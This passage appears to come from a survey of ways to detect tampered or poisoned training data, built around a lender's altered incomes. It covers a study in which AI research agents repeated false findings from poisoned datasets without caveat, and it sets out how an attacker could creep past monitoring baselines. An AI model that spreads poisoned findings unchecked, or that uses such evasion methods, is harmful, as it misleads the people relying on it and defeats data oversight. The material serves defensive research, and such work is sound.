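*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a system that tracks each example through training. FG-Trac logs whether an example was used for training or testing and when the model last used it. It also estimates how much one example influenced the model's answer on another. To do this, it calculates how the model's settings would have to change to reduce the error on each of the two examples at several saved stages of training, then adds up how much those changes agree. FG-Trac combines the logs in a Merkle tree and publishes the root on a blockchain. The lender could use such a log to confirm that the 300 deleted rows stayed out of training.

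These are the costs that the three teams measured:

| Measured by | Task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spoczynski and colleagues | Further training of existing language models | Less than 8% extra training time |
| Belhajjame and colleagues | Preparing three tables of 1,000 to 32,561 rows | 0.36 to 10.44 MB of memory, under 2 seconds |
| Chen and colleagues | Training on CIFAR-10 pictures | 1.7% longer per pass through the data, 1.2 GB of logs |
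| Chen and colleagues | Training on brain scans of 871 people | 2.48 times as long per pass, 1.07 GB of logs |
| Chen and colleagues | Training on brain scans of 582 people | 2.93 times as long per pass, 0.48 GB of logs |

Spoczynski and colleagues call their figures preliminary. The smallest table in the second row, which contains German credit records, needed only 0.36 MB, so a lender could easily store this kind of record. For the same three tables, the cell-by-cell method of Chapman and colleagues took between 187 MB and 4 GB. FG-Trac's storage needs vary much more, from about 20 kilobytes of log per picture to more than a megabyte per person in the larger brain-scan dataset. Its accuracy figures were almost the same with and without logging.

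Chen and colleagues recovered the full history of every example, and every recomputed Merkle root matched the published one. This check confirmed that the logging worked but didn't test the logging against an attacker. They say that FG-Trac doesn't address operators who bypass the logging or suppress entries before publication.

### Checking preparation without seeing the data

A replay requires the old version, which an outside auditor may have no right to see. Li, Halimi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Model and Preprocessing Verification for Machine Learning*, tried to check a model's data preparation without that version. The data's owner adds random noise to every value and shares only the noisy copy. The auditor trains one model on a correctly prepared version of this copy and others on versions with one or more preparation steps left out. The auditor then runs 500 test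 cases through these models and the owner's. For each case, every model returns a prediction and an estimate of how much each feature contributed to it. If the outputs of the owner's model look more like those of the models trained on badly prepared data, the owner probably skipped a step.

The average size of the noise, before the software trims values back into their normal range, is

(largest value − smallest value) / *ε*,

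where a smaller *ε* means more privacy. If the lender's incomes run from $5,000 to $205,000, an *ε* of 10 moves each income by $20,000 on average, and an *ε* of 1 by $200,000.

Li and colleagues tested this on records of diabetes, income and student results. When the auditor only had to decide whether preparation was complete, accuracy was above 80 per cent in most cases with little noise and usually above 50 per cent with a lot. It was harder to identify which steps the owner had skipped, which had 15 possible answers. Accuracy on that task stayed below 20 per cent under the heaviest noise. With the least noise, the better of two methods was correct in almost every diabetes case and in more than 80 per cent of the income cases.

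The auditor could easily tell when the owner had failed to balance the labels, which changes a dataset a great deal, but had trouble telling when the owner had left duplicates in. This is a serious weakness for the lender, whose declaration includes removing 300 duplicates. The method would probably also miss the 40 altered incomes, because a backdoored model behaves normally on test cases that lack the trigger. Li and colleagues assume an honest owner who may have made a mistake, and they don't claim to detect fraud. A lender that can't share its table could instead run a replay inside the kind of isolated hardware Atlas uses and give the auditor only the signed result.

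### AI agents and poisoned datasets

People who download public data often have neither the old version nor a declaration they can trust. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (July 2026), Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested how AI research agents cope in this position. They took public datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and traffic stops, made poisoned copies that supported false conclusions, added misleading notes, and uploaded the copies to data-sharing sites. The copies were private, so nobody else could download them, but they looked public to the agents.

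Three widely used agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) were then asked to research these topics, without any mention of a dataset. The agents downloaded the poisoned copy in 84 per cent of 450 runs and reported its false findings without caveat in 49.6 per cent. They noticed something wrong in only 6 per cent, and usually attributed it to an honest mistake.

Gyevnár and colleagues then tested two possible defences in another 450 trials. One was an instruction to behave like a rigorous, sceptical scientist. The other combined that instruction with a provenance audit, in which the agent had to look for papers that cited the dataset, check signs of popularity such as downloads, run simple statistics, compare the data with related datasets, and consider whether somebody had manipulated it.

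| | No defence | Scientist instruction | Instruction and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the poisoned data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False findings appeared, with or without caveats | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

With the audit, no run ended with false findings without a caveat, compared with 16.7 per cent of runs under the instruction alone. The audit also led agents to advise against using genuine datasets in three cases, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. Inconsistency with related datasets was the strongest predictor of a high-risk verdict, followed by statistical oddities such as impossible values.

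The audit is a search for warning signs, not a replay, and in one topic a comparison with the original data would have found much more. That data came from a study of how using AI affects people's motivation. In the poisoned copy, Gyevnár and colleagues had changed the motivation scores only for participants who lost access to the AI tool, a partial edit. Comparing the two tables would have listed every altered score. The attack worked best on this topic, producing false findings with no caveat in 68.9 per cent of the original runs. For hiring and traffic stops, the poisoned copies contained invented rows for recent years, and a comparison would have shown only that those rows were new.

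Even agents that had downloaded both versions sometimes doubted the genuine one, because the notes with the poisoned copy criticised the genuine version's methods. A reviewer has to check an unknown uploader's declaration as well as the data. The agents in this experiment analysed the data but weren't trained on it, so the percentages don't show how often poisoned training data would get past a similar audit.

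### When the declared operation is the attack

The main objection to all these methods is that a signed and declared operation can be malicious. Suppose an insider adds a line to the lender's target pattern: "Where the repair script cannot verify an income, replace it with the default, 61.777." If the replay uses the same list of unverified incomes, the expected version contains the same 40 values and there are no residual cells. The signatures and logs show that an authorised employee did exactly what the declaration describes.

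The insider has at least had to put the edit in writing, where a colleague can read it. Reviewing eight lines is much easier than reviewing 48,500 cells. The reviewer should check most closely any line that names individual applicants, depends on the outcome or relies on a list stored elsewhere. Here the edit depends entirely on the list of unverified incomes, so the reviewer should ask for the evidence behind it and contact a few of the applicants' employers. Code needs the same scrutiny, since a short, harmless-looking script can read its instructions from another file.

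Review works better if the author can't also be the reviewer. Under separation of duties, one person writes the declaration, another approves it, a third runs it and a fourth does the replay. Spoczynski and colleagues describe a tool, in-toto, that can enforce part of this by checking that only the expected people carried out each step and that the steps happened in the right order. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice or a stolen key. But a small lender may not have four suitable people, and approval adds little protection if the approver signs every request without reading it.

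The remaining defence is to check the effects of edits as well as the operations. The reviewer can run the label test on declared edits too, and the 40 replaced incomes would fail it. The target pattern can also limit effects. For example, the lender might require that no branch's default rate moves by more than one percentage point, and that employment type keeps at least 0.07 bits of information about the outcome. Merging salaried and retired applicants would meet the second limit, but merging salaried and unemployed applicants would not, however many people had signed the request. Such limits catch only the effects somebody thought to measure, and an edit that favours a single future applicant might stay within all of them.

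## Learning the expected changes from past versions

If nobody declared the changes in advance, a reviewer can sometimes infer the usual ones from past revisions. Many teams prepare the same kind of table every day or month, and their earlier revisions show how many rows are normally removed and how many cells are corrected. A revision far outside those ranges deserves a closer look.

### A baseline for the lender

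Suppose that the lender prepares a fresh batch of about 10,000 loans each month and has kept the raw and prepared versions of the last eight batches. The reviewer can describe each revision with four kinds of number:

- the share of rows deleted
- the share of cells changed in each column
- the number of cells that break the best rule for their column
- the shift in each column's distribution, such as a rise or fall in its average since earlier months

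For each number, the reviewer calculates the average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* over the past revisions, and flags a new value outside the range

*μ* ± *zσ*,

where *z* is often 3. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, give the same formula for daily data at Meta, using the seven most recent days.

In the lender's eight past months, clerks' corrections left 5, 8, 3, 6, 10, 4, 7 and 5 incomes that didn't fit the division by 1,000. The average is 6 and the standard deviation 2.27, so the upper limit is 12.8. The new version compares with the past like this:

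| Measure | Past average | Standard deviation | New version | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows deleted | 2.75% | 0.61 points | 3% | 0.4*σ* |
| Income cells changed | 100% | 0 | 100% | none |
| Incomes that break the column's rule | 6 | 2.27 | 40 | 15*σ* |
| Average income after preparation | $48,100 | $200 | $48,200 | 0.5*σ* |

Only the third measure reveals the 40 altered incomes. The edits probably shift the average income by less than it normally varies from month to month, so a reviewer who kept only summary statistics of each batch, without matching old rows to new ones, would probably miss them.

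With only eight months of history, the true standard deviation could easily be twice the estimate, although even then 40 misfits would be more than seven standard deviations above average. If a measure has never varied, its normal range has no width, so any change will set off an alarm. For example, if no label changed in those eight months, the first legitimate correction of a label will set one off.

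### Auto-Validate-by-History

Choosing measures and limits by hand is impractical for a company with thousands of tables. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) automates the choice for data that arrives in regular batches. The software examines one column at a time and can choose from many statistics. For numbers, these include the row count, mean, minimum, maximum, share of distinct values and share of cells filled in. For text, they include the average length and the number of distinct values. Other statistics measure the distance between the distributions of two successive batches.

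The software works as follows:

1. Calculate each statistic for every past batch, and find its average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*.
2. If a statistic has a trend or a weekly cycle, replace it with the differences between batches. Daily row counts of 100,000, 103,000 and 105,000 become increases of 3,000 and 2,000.
3. Build many possible constraints, each of which accepts values within some distance *β* of the average. Calculate an upper bound on how often each constraint would flag a good batch.
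4. Damage a copy of the column in 60 ways, covering ten common kinds of fault, and record which faults each constraint catches. The faults include multiplying numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000, blanking cells and mixing in values from a neighbouring column.
5. Repeatedly add the constraint that catches the most new faults relative to its false-alarm bound, as long as the bounds add up to no more than a chosen limit, such as 0.1 per cent.
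6. Compare the result with the best single constraint, and keep whichever catches more faults.

Finding the best set of constraints would take too long, but Tu and colleagues prove that, even in the worst case, this shortcut catches at least 32 per cent as many of the simulated faults as the best set would. In their example, a table has always had one row for each of the 50 US states. "Exactly 50 distinct values" is then an excellent constraint, because it never flags a good batch but catches most kinds of damage.

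The false-alarm bound in step 3 depends on the kind of statistic:

| Statistic | Bound on false alarms | *β* needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Any (Chebyshev's inequality) | (*σ*/*β*)² | 31.6*σ* |
| Distances, where only large values are a concern (Cantelli's inequality) | *σ*² / (*β*² + *σ*²) | 31.6*σ* |
| Averages and shares (normal approximation) | area in the two tails of a bell curve | 3.3*σ* |

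If the lender's reviewer added the number of misfitting incomes as a statistic and used Chebyshev's inequality, the limit would be about 78, and the 40 altered incomes would pass. The normal approximation would lower the limit to about 13, but it assumes that corrections happen independently, and one repair script can make dozens at once. A reviewer therefore has to choose between a safe but loose limit and a tighter one that may cause more false alarms than promised.

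### Results on Microsoft's data

Tu and colleagues followed 2,000 columns of data, half numeric and half categorical, through 60 consecutive runs of production pipelines at Microsoft. They describe these columns as 2,000 pipelines. To measure false alarms, they gave the software 30 batches at a time and checked whether it flagged the next real batch as faulty, for a total of 60,000 tests. They counted every alarm as false because engineers would already have fixed any serious fault. An inspection of 100 of the columns found no faults.

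In 40,000 tests of how many faults their method caught, the researchers replaced the next batch with a similar column from elsewhere in Microsoft's data. They also ran tests with the ten kinds of simulated fault. In both sets of tests, the method had the best combination of few false alarms and many faults caught, ahead of more than 20 others. It worked best with 28 days of history but remained competitive with seven. It typically needed only two or three constraints per column, few enough for an engineer to read. It also detected all three real incidents that engineers had reported to the researchers, including a daily file that had grown from about 4 to 21 kilobytes.

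These are good results for finding accidents, but they provide little evidence about tampering because no test included a malicious edit. The part of the evaluation that used simulated faults also favours the method, because the same ten kinds of fault were used to choose the constraints and to test them. The hardest faults to detect in numeric columns were small ones that changed or removed occasional digits, because such changes may barely affect a column's distribution. An attacker who alters a few ordinary-looking values would be hard to detect for the same reason.

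### Change rules

The lender's baseline treats each column separately, but changes in different columns are often related. Sharma and Chiang (2026), in *Data Profiling for Change Rules*, introduce rules that limit how much one column may change when another changes by a given amount. One of their examples concerns blood tests:

if the red blood cell count rises by 0 to 2, haemoglobin should rise by 0.2 to 0.9.

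A "change" here is the difference between neighbouring rows of a single table sorted by red blood cell count, not between two versions of the same row. The software, CR-Miner, calculates these differences and tries wider and wider ranges until one covers a long enough unbroken run of neighbouring rows. It then pairs the ranges for different columns and keeps a pair if both ranges hold over the same long run, by default at least 90 per cent of the table. A further step checks whether a change is unusual given recent changes in related columns.

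Sharma and Chiang tested CR-Miner on tables of blood tests, employment, weather and electricity use, with about 50,000 to 100,000 rows each. On average it was 40 to 50 per cent faster than FastDD, an existing program that compares all pairs of rows, though it was slower on the largest samples of employment data. They also scored how well a classifier recognised abnormal changes, but the labels for which changes were abnormal came from a formula in their own software. They did not test whether the rules find errors or tampering.

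Some of the rules would be too loose for that purpose. One allows electricity use in one zone to change by anything from −9,211 to 5,711 when humidity changes by −6.7 to 96.8, so an altered value would have to be extreme to break it.

The idea could still help compare versions if the reviewer matched rows by applicant number instead of sorting them. Suppose that in past months, clerks who corrected an income nearly always corrected the employment type in the same row. Forty rows in which only the income was corrected would then be unusual, even in a month with many corrections. Nobody appears to have tested change rules in this form.

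### Gradual and abrupt changes

The speed of a change may also help distinguish poisoning from legitimate change. The NSA guidance associates gradual change with drift and abrupt change with poisoning, on the grounds that attackers often want to affect a model's performance quickly and significantly. This reasoning fits attackers who want to degrade a model better than those who want to plant a backdoor.

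Honest changes are often abrupt. Tu and colleagues describe a program at Google that switched from recording the age of web documents in days to recording it in hours, so that 30 became 720. At Amazon, a language code changed from "en-gb" to "en-GB". The survey *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) lists sudden drift as a standard type, along with seasonal changes such as the rise in fraud around Black Friday. Its example of gradual drift is fraudsters who adapt their methods over months, so dishonest people may cause even slow drift.

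Even if the rule is right on average, it may not raise the probability of malice much. Suppose 60 per cent of malicious changes are abrupt, compared with 20 per cent of legitimate ones. If one change in 1,000 is malicious, learning that a change was abrupt raises the probability that it is malicious to about 3 in 1,000.

A patient attacker can also make changes gradually. If somebody had altered two of the lender's incomes each month, none of the eight past months would have crossed the limit of 12.8. After 20 months, a model trained on all the batches would have 40 altered rows in its training data. Adding up the misfits over time makes this easier to detect. Honest corrections should total about 120 in 20 months, so 160 would be about four standard deviations too many if the reviewer knew the true monthly average. If the reviewer has to estimate that average from only eight months, the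 same excess is about two standard deviations, which is not conclusive.

Software that watches for drift doesn't reliably separate the two causes either. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, trained models on a stream of network traffic and gave some of the training rows wrong labels. One of their drift detectors, EDDM, monitors a model's mistakes and raises an alarm when they start to come closer together. These are the results for two models without any defence:

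| Model | Training labels altered | Accuracy | Drift alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree (one decision tree) | 0% | 94.2% | 13 |
| Hoeffding tree | 40% | 94.2% | 13 |
| Hoeffding tree | 100% | 5.8% | 10 |
| Leveraging bagging (a group of models) | 0% | 89.8% | 0 |
| Leveraging bagging | 40% | 19.1% | 15 |
| Leveraging bagging | 100% | 5.8% | 10 |

The group of models produced alarms only when the data was poisoned, but the single tree produced more alarms on clean data than when every label was wrong. The number of alarms is therefore informative only if the reviewer knows how many the same model normally produces.

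Attackers can also design their data to evade the detector. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes an attacker who knows the real data well and inserts a consistent false pattern. Because the false rows resemble each other, they don't look like outliers, and the model may adapt to them as if the real data had changed. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common detectors can miss some drifts entirely. But an attack that fools a model may not fool its drift detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the detectors used alongside them.

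### When the history is already corrupted

Every learned baseline depends on its history. Tu and colleagues assume that past batches are free of faults, because engineers usually check the first few runs of a new pipeline by hand. This assumption is reasonable for accidental errors that appear later, but it gives no protection against an insider who altered the data from the start. If somebody had changed about 40 incomes in every past month of the lender's data, another 40 changes would look normal.

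*Random Partitioning Forest for Point-Wise and Collective Anomaly Detection* (2020), a paper on detecting network intrusions, concludes that tampering with training data is almost impossible to detect without an unpoisoned reference. Frequent accidental faults also make detection harder, because they no longer stand out as anomalies. Shankar and colleagues tested their methods on two Instagram datasets, with alarm limits set to catch 90 per cent of failures. On the first dataset, the share of alarms that were real was 2.9 times as high with their best method as with an earlier one. On the second, where between 44 and 59 per cent of days counted as failures, it was only 1.3 times as high.

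One large, legitimate correction can also make the limits too high. Suppose that in the latest of the eight months, the team had corrected 600 monthly incomes at branch 7. The average number of misfits would rise to 80 and the standard deviation to 210, so the next revision could contain up to 710 misfits without raising an alarm. The median is less affected by one unusual month. If the reviewer uses it instead of the average, and estimates the spread from the median distance to it, the limit is about 15.

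A baseline that moves forward each month lets an attacker raise the limit deliberately. Suppose that someone knows the lender's limit and makes just enough edits each month to stay below it:

| Month of the attack | Upper limit | Misfits, including honest corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 12 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 3 | 21.2 | 21 |
| 4 | 27.9 | 27 |
| 5 | 37.1 | 37 |
| 6 | 51.1 | 40 |

By the sixth month, the baseline accepts a revision with 40 misfits, which it would have flagged at the start.

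This kind of attack isn't always so easy. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested gradual poisoning against a neural network that learns the normal behaviour of a signal and keeps updating itself. The attacker supplied signals that moved in small steps from the normal pattern towards the attack. To hide one fairly large attack, the attacker needed more poisoned samples than there were training samples. Neither of the two methods tested could hide a significant attack at another point in the signal. The lender's simple limit is much easier to move, because each new month makes up an eighth of the baseline.

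The reviewer can make the baseline harder to move by comparing each revision with a fixed early baseline as well as the recent one. A flagged revision should stay out of the baseline until someone has explained it. Meta's system similarly ignores past days that engineers know to be faulty. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends keeping old versions of data and models so that a team can return to a good one. The team needs evidence of which version was good, which it can get, for example, by replaying the version's declared changes or comparing the data with the original loan documents.

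### Why most alarms are false

Even with a clean history, most alarms will be false if malicious revisions are rare. Suppose that a company makes 2,000 revisions, of which 2 are malicious. Its detector catches 90 per cent of malicious revisions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. On average, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
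| Honest | 40.0 | 1,958.0 | 1,998 |
| Total | 41.8 | 1,958.2 | 2,000 |

About 4 per cent of alarms (1.8 / 41.8) are real. Catching every malicious revision would raise that share only to 4.8 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 47 per cent.

Small false-alarm rates add up when there are many checks. Four measures on each of five columns make 20 checks, and if each has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, together they can flag up to 2 per cent of honest revisions. Poorly chosen rules cause far more false alarms. *Auto-Validate* (Song and He, 2021) tested the rules that two widely used tools suggest automatically from existing data. On columns of text at Microsoft, the rules suggested by Google's tool caused false alarms in more than 90 per cent of columns, and those suggested by Amazon's in more than 20 per cent. Given a column of dates from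 March 2019, Google's tool suggested accepting only those dates, so 1 April would set off an alarm.

People start to ignore alarms like these. Engineers at Meta used to receive an alert whenever the share of filled-in cells in a feature fell by more than 30 per cent. Shankar and colleagues report that there were so many false alarms that engineers silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method. The replacement groups related features and raises an alarm when a whole group behaves unusually, so that one fault doesn't set off many alarms. Grouping could also make a malicious edit to a single feature harder to detect, because the other features in the group would dilute its effect.

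The interview study *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) describes a company that was building a model to decide which alerts to show, based on how often engineers had acted on earlier alerts of the same type. This makes sense for routine faults but is dangerous for tampering, because if 24 of every 25 alerts of some type are false, the model may learn to hide all alerts of that type, including the real one.

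### Ranking alarms for review

Ranking the alarms is better than hiding them. A reviewer might start with revisions that fall furthest outside the normal range, affect an important feature or change rows that share a label. A second test can also help filter out false alarms. Suppose every malicious revision fails the label test, along with 5 per cent of honest ones. Applying it to the 42 flagged revisions would leave about 2 honest and 1.8 malicious, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but an honest repair script could easily fail both.

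An alarm should lead to a review rather than an accusation, because 40 of the 42 people responsible for the flagged revisions did nothing wrong. During the review, the company can train on the previous version instead of the flagged one, though the model will become outdated if reviews take too long.

The reviewer also has to decide which edits to check. *Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) proposes checking a random sample of the changed rows and accepting the whole revision if enough of them are correct. This controls the general error rate but is a poor defence against a small attack. A sample of 100 rows from the lender's table would probably miss all the altered incomes, and the revision might pass even if the sample included one or two. The reviewer should therefore check the 40 misfitting rows first.

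### Tests on real malicious edits

No published study appears to have learned a baseline from past versions of a training table and tested it on real revisions containing known malicious edits. Tu and colleagues used swapped columns and simulated faults, and Shankar and colleagues studied real drops in model performance without looking for attacks.

The closest evidence comes from Wikidata, a public database of facts that anyone can edit. Vandalism there can spread to other products. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 case in which iPhone users who asked for Bulgaria's national anthem were told it was "Despacito", a pop song.

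*Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition based on 82 million edits that people had made since 2012. Administrators and other trusted editors had reversed about 198,000 of these, or 0.24 per cent, with a tool meant for vandalism. A manual check indicated that 86 per cent of the reversed edits were vandalism. The best of the five entries gave a random vandal edit a higher score than a random ordinary one 94.7 per cent of the time. But its average precision, the share of flagged edits that were vandalism averaged over different thresholds, was only about 46 per cent. When vandalism is rare, a detector that usually scores vandal edits above ordinary ones can still raise many false alarms.

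Heindorf and colleagues estimate that the history also contained about 800,000 unlabelled vandal edits, four times as many as the labelled ones. Anyone who treated all the unlabelled edits as honest would have been learning partly from vandalism.

Ranking worked well on Wikidata, but finding the last few cases took a lot of effort. With the system that Trokhymovych and colleagues built, volunteers would need to review these shares of edits:

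| Vandalism caught | Edits to review |
|---|---|
| 70% | 4% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 29% |

With the system in use at the time, reviewers would have had to check 55 per cent of edits to catch 99 per cent of vandalism. An earlier detector, described in *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017), caught 89 per cent of vandalism while reducing the workload by 98 per cent.

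A lender would probably get worse results than these. The detectors learned from many thousands of labelled examples of vandalism, and a lender may have none. They also judged individual edits and often relied on who made them. Sarabadani and colleagues say theirs draws heavily on the editor's characteristics. New and anonymous users commit more of the vandalism on Wikidata, but an insider at the lender may have years of honest edits on record. Vandals also tend to make conspicuous changes, whereas someone planting a backdoor tries to make changes that look ordinary.

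*WiDiff* (2026) could be a starting point for a better test. It extracts changes from Wikidata's edit history, which includes real-world updates, corrections, vandalism and disputes between editors. Researchers could learn normal ranges from earlier changes and check whether later vandalism falls outside them, but they would need reliable labels for the vandalism.

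## Finding altered cells without an earlier version

A reviewer without a trusted earlier copy can't compute a change mask or replay a declared operation. People who download public data or buy a table from a supplier are usually in this position. They can still look for values that don't fit the rest of the table, traces of the process that produced the values, and examples that behave oddly during model training.

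### Outlying rows and outlying cells

In statistics, an outlier has traditionally meant a whole row that doesn't belong with the others, such as a business loan in a table of personal loans. But sometimes only one cell in a row is wrong, as when a clerk types an age of 350 instead of 35. Statisticians call such a cell a cellwise outlier.

Even if few cells are wrong, many rows can be affected. Suppose that each cell has a probability *e* of being altered, independently of the others, and that the table has *d* columns. A row is untouched only if all *d* of its cells are, which has a probability of (1 − *e*)^*d*. The expected share of affected rows is therefore

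1 − (1 − *e*)^*d*.

| Cells altered | Columns | Rows affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 5% | 14 | 51% |
| 5% | 70 | 97% |

The last two rows are examples from *Cellwise Outliers*, a review by Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026). They explain that methods for finding outlying rows need at least half of the rows to be clean. In a table with 100 columns, random errors in 0.7 per cent of cells would break that condition. If 1 per cent of cells were altered, deleting every affected row would remove 63 per cent of the table, nearly all of it good data.

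The formula assumes that the altered cells are scattered at random, which is more realistic for typing errors than for an attack. In the lender's new version, the 40 altered incomes are in 40 different rows, or 0.4 per cent of the table's rows. Nearly all the rows are therefore clean, and the altered ones are hard to find because they look ordinary.

### Predicting each cell from related columns

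A value can be ordinary for its column but odd for its row. Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche (2017), in *Detecting Deviating Data Cells*, use the relations between numerical columns to find such values. Their algorithm has eight steps:

1. Rescale each column by subtracting a typical value and dividing by a typical spread. Both estimates are robust, so a few extreme values hardly affect them.
2. Set aside any cell that is more than 2.576 spreads from the centre. In a bell-shaped column, this includes about 1 per cent of the clean cells.
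3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns from the remaining cells. If it is at least 0.5, positive or negative, fit a line that predicts one column from the other.
4. Predict each cell by averaging the predictions from the related columns in the same row, with more weight on stronger correlations. The cell's own value also counts, unless step 2 set it aside.
5. Averaging pulls predictions towards the centre, so multiply each column's predictions by a factor that corrects for this.
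6. Subtract the prediction from the actual value and divide by the typical gap for that column. Flag the cell if the result is above 2.576 or below −2.576.
7. Flag a whole row if its gaps are unusually large overall.
8. Undo the rescaling, and produce a copy of the table with predictions in place of flagged and missing cells.

The algorithm compares columns in pairs because larger groups are more likely to include a bad cell. If 10 per cent of cells are bad, 81 per cent of pairs are clean, but only 35 per cent of groups of ten are.

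Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche tried the method on a table of 297 cars from the television programme *Top Gear*. It flagged a Peugeot 107's listed weight of 210 kilograms, an obvious error that checking the weight column alone also caught. It also flagged a Corvette's engine size, which was not very unusual by itself but was large given the car's other measurements.

A flagged cell may be correct. In a table of death rates for French men from 1816 to 2010, the method flagged real spikes in mortality among young adults during the Franco-Prussian war and both world wars. In simulations, the method worked much better than column-by-column checks when some columns were strongly correlated, but only about as well as those checks when correlations were low.

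Researchers have since used the method in epidemiology, genetics and archaeology, according to Hubert and colleagues, and a faster version can handle tables with many more columns. Newer methods flag cells and fit a statistical model at the same time, because the harm an odd cell does depends on the model. One of them, cellMCD, looks for a set of cells that fit together well, with a penalty for each cell it leaves out so that it doesn't discard too many. Hubert and colleagues still list tables that mix numbers and categories as a topic for future research, nine years after Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche named non-numerical columns as a gap.

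### Why an income of 61.777 passes

The lender's table is one of these mixed tables. Take a typical income of $48,200 and a standard deviation of $20,000. The altered value is then

(61.777 − 48.2) / 20 = 0.68

standard deviations above the centre. A column check with a limit of 2.576 would flag only incomes above about $99,700.

The other columns don't help much. Employment type and branch are categories, even when the team writes them as numbers, so the algorithm can use only age. If the correlation between age and income is below 0.5, the algorithm ignores age. If the correlation is exactly 0.5, age predicts income so imprecisely that an income could be about $44,600 away from its prediction without the algorithm flagging it. The edit changed applicant 2977's income by only $25,877.

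A column more closely related to income would help. Suppose the lender also recorded each applicant's yearly bank deposits, which have a correlation of 0.9 with income, and applicant 2977's deposits were typical of somebody earning $35,900. The income predicted from deposits alone would be about $37,100. The recorded income would differ from this by $24,600, which is 2.8 times the typical gap and enough to flag the cell. But altered incomes within about $22,500 of their predictions would still pass, and the check would also flag about 97 of the 9,660 unaltered incomes.

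### Invented car mileages

People who make up data can leave traces even when they keep every value within a normal range. A well-known example is a 2012 *PNAS* paper on dishonesty that has since been retracted. In one of its studies, a car insurer asked customers to report their odometer readings and sign a statement that the information was true. The paper reported that customers who signed at the top of the form declared 2,400 more miles, on average, than those who signed at the bottom.

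In August 2021, Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspect research, published an analysis of the data file. A team of anonymous researchers had found most of the evidence. The file had 13,488 rows, each with an older and a newer reading for up to four cars, and it had four peculiarities:

- **Distances.** Most people drive a moderate amount, and few drive very little or a great deal. In this file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common. For the first car, 1,339 customers had driven between 45,000 and 50,000 miles, and none had driven further.
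- **Rounding.** Many of the older readings ended in 00 or 000, as one would expect when people write down large numbers. In the newer readings, round numbers were no more common than others.
- **Near-copies.** The older readings for the first car were in two fonts, with exactly 6,744 rows in each. All 22 customers with four cars in the first font had a "twin" in the second, whose four readings were each higher by less than 1,000 miles. In a million simulations, chance never produced such similar groups.
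- **Rounding by font.** The older readings were often round in the first font but not in the second.

Data Colada concluded that somebody had copied half of the rows, adding a random number of up to 1,000 to each older reading. Somebody had also generated all the newer readings by adding random numbers of up to 50,000 to the older ones.

An outlier test would have missed nearly all of this, because a car can easily travel 31,000 miles between readings. The evidence was in the distribution of values in whole columns and in similarities between rows. Another clue, a difference in fonts, would have been lost if the file had been converted to plain text, which is how training data is often stored.

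In the lender's table, the equivalent trace is repetition. Data Colada has described a test for values that repeat too often, which it applied to measurements of hand sanitiser. The reviewer splits each number into its whole and decimal parts, shuffles the decimal parts among the rows, and counts how often values repeat by chance. Suppose that 195 of the lender's incomes begin with 61, including the altered ones, and that 50 incomes in the whole column end in .777. After shuffling, the expected number of incomes equal to 61.777 is

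195 × 50 / 9,700 ≈ 1.

The table has 40, so this test would find the altered rows without an earlier version, though a repair script's default value would look the same.

### Watching how a model learns

Poisoned examples may also behave differently during training. Telltale, which Gao, Peng and colleagues present in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), looks for this difference without needing any data known to be clean:

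1. Train a neural network and record its error on each example after every pass through the data.
2. Keep only the later part of each record, after the network's overall error has levelled off.
3. Compress each record to reduce noise, then use a Fourier transform to describe how strongly the error fluctuates at different frequencies.
4. Group similar records together. Poisoned examples tend to fall outside the main group.

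The frequencies matter because the raw error records of clean and poisoned examples overlap heavily. In one test, leaving out the Fourier transform raised Telltale's false positive rate to about 40 per cent.

The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of at least 95.52 per cent and a false-alarm rate of at most 0.61 per cent, but some of the detailed results are slightly worse:

| Test | Poisoned examples detected | Clean examples flagged |
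|---|---|---|
| Pictures with an added patch, 1% poisoned | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| Altered pictures with correct labels, 0.05% poisoned | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| Recordings of spoken digits, 1% poisoned | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Pictures with no poisoning | – | 1.24% |

The second test used CIFAR-10, with about 25 of its 50,000 training pictures poisoned. Telltale found 24 of them but also flagged about 305 clean pictures, so only 7 per cent of the pictures it flagged were poisoned. It still flagged a much smaller share of clean pictures than two earlier methods, which flagged 37 per cent and 6.59 per cent.

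In two tests, Telltale's false alarms fell disproportionately on clean pictures that the trained model had misclassified, which made up about 59 per cent of the total. In a loan table, accurate but surprising rows, such as one for a well-paid applicant who defaulted, might be flagged for the same reason.

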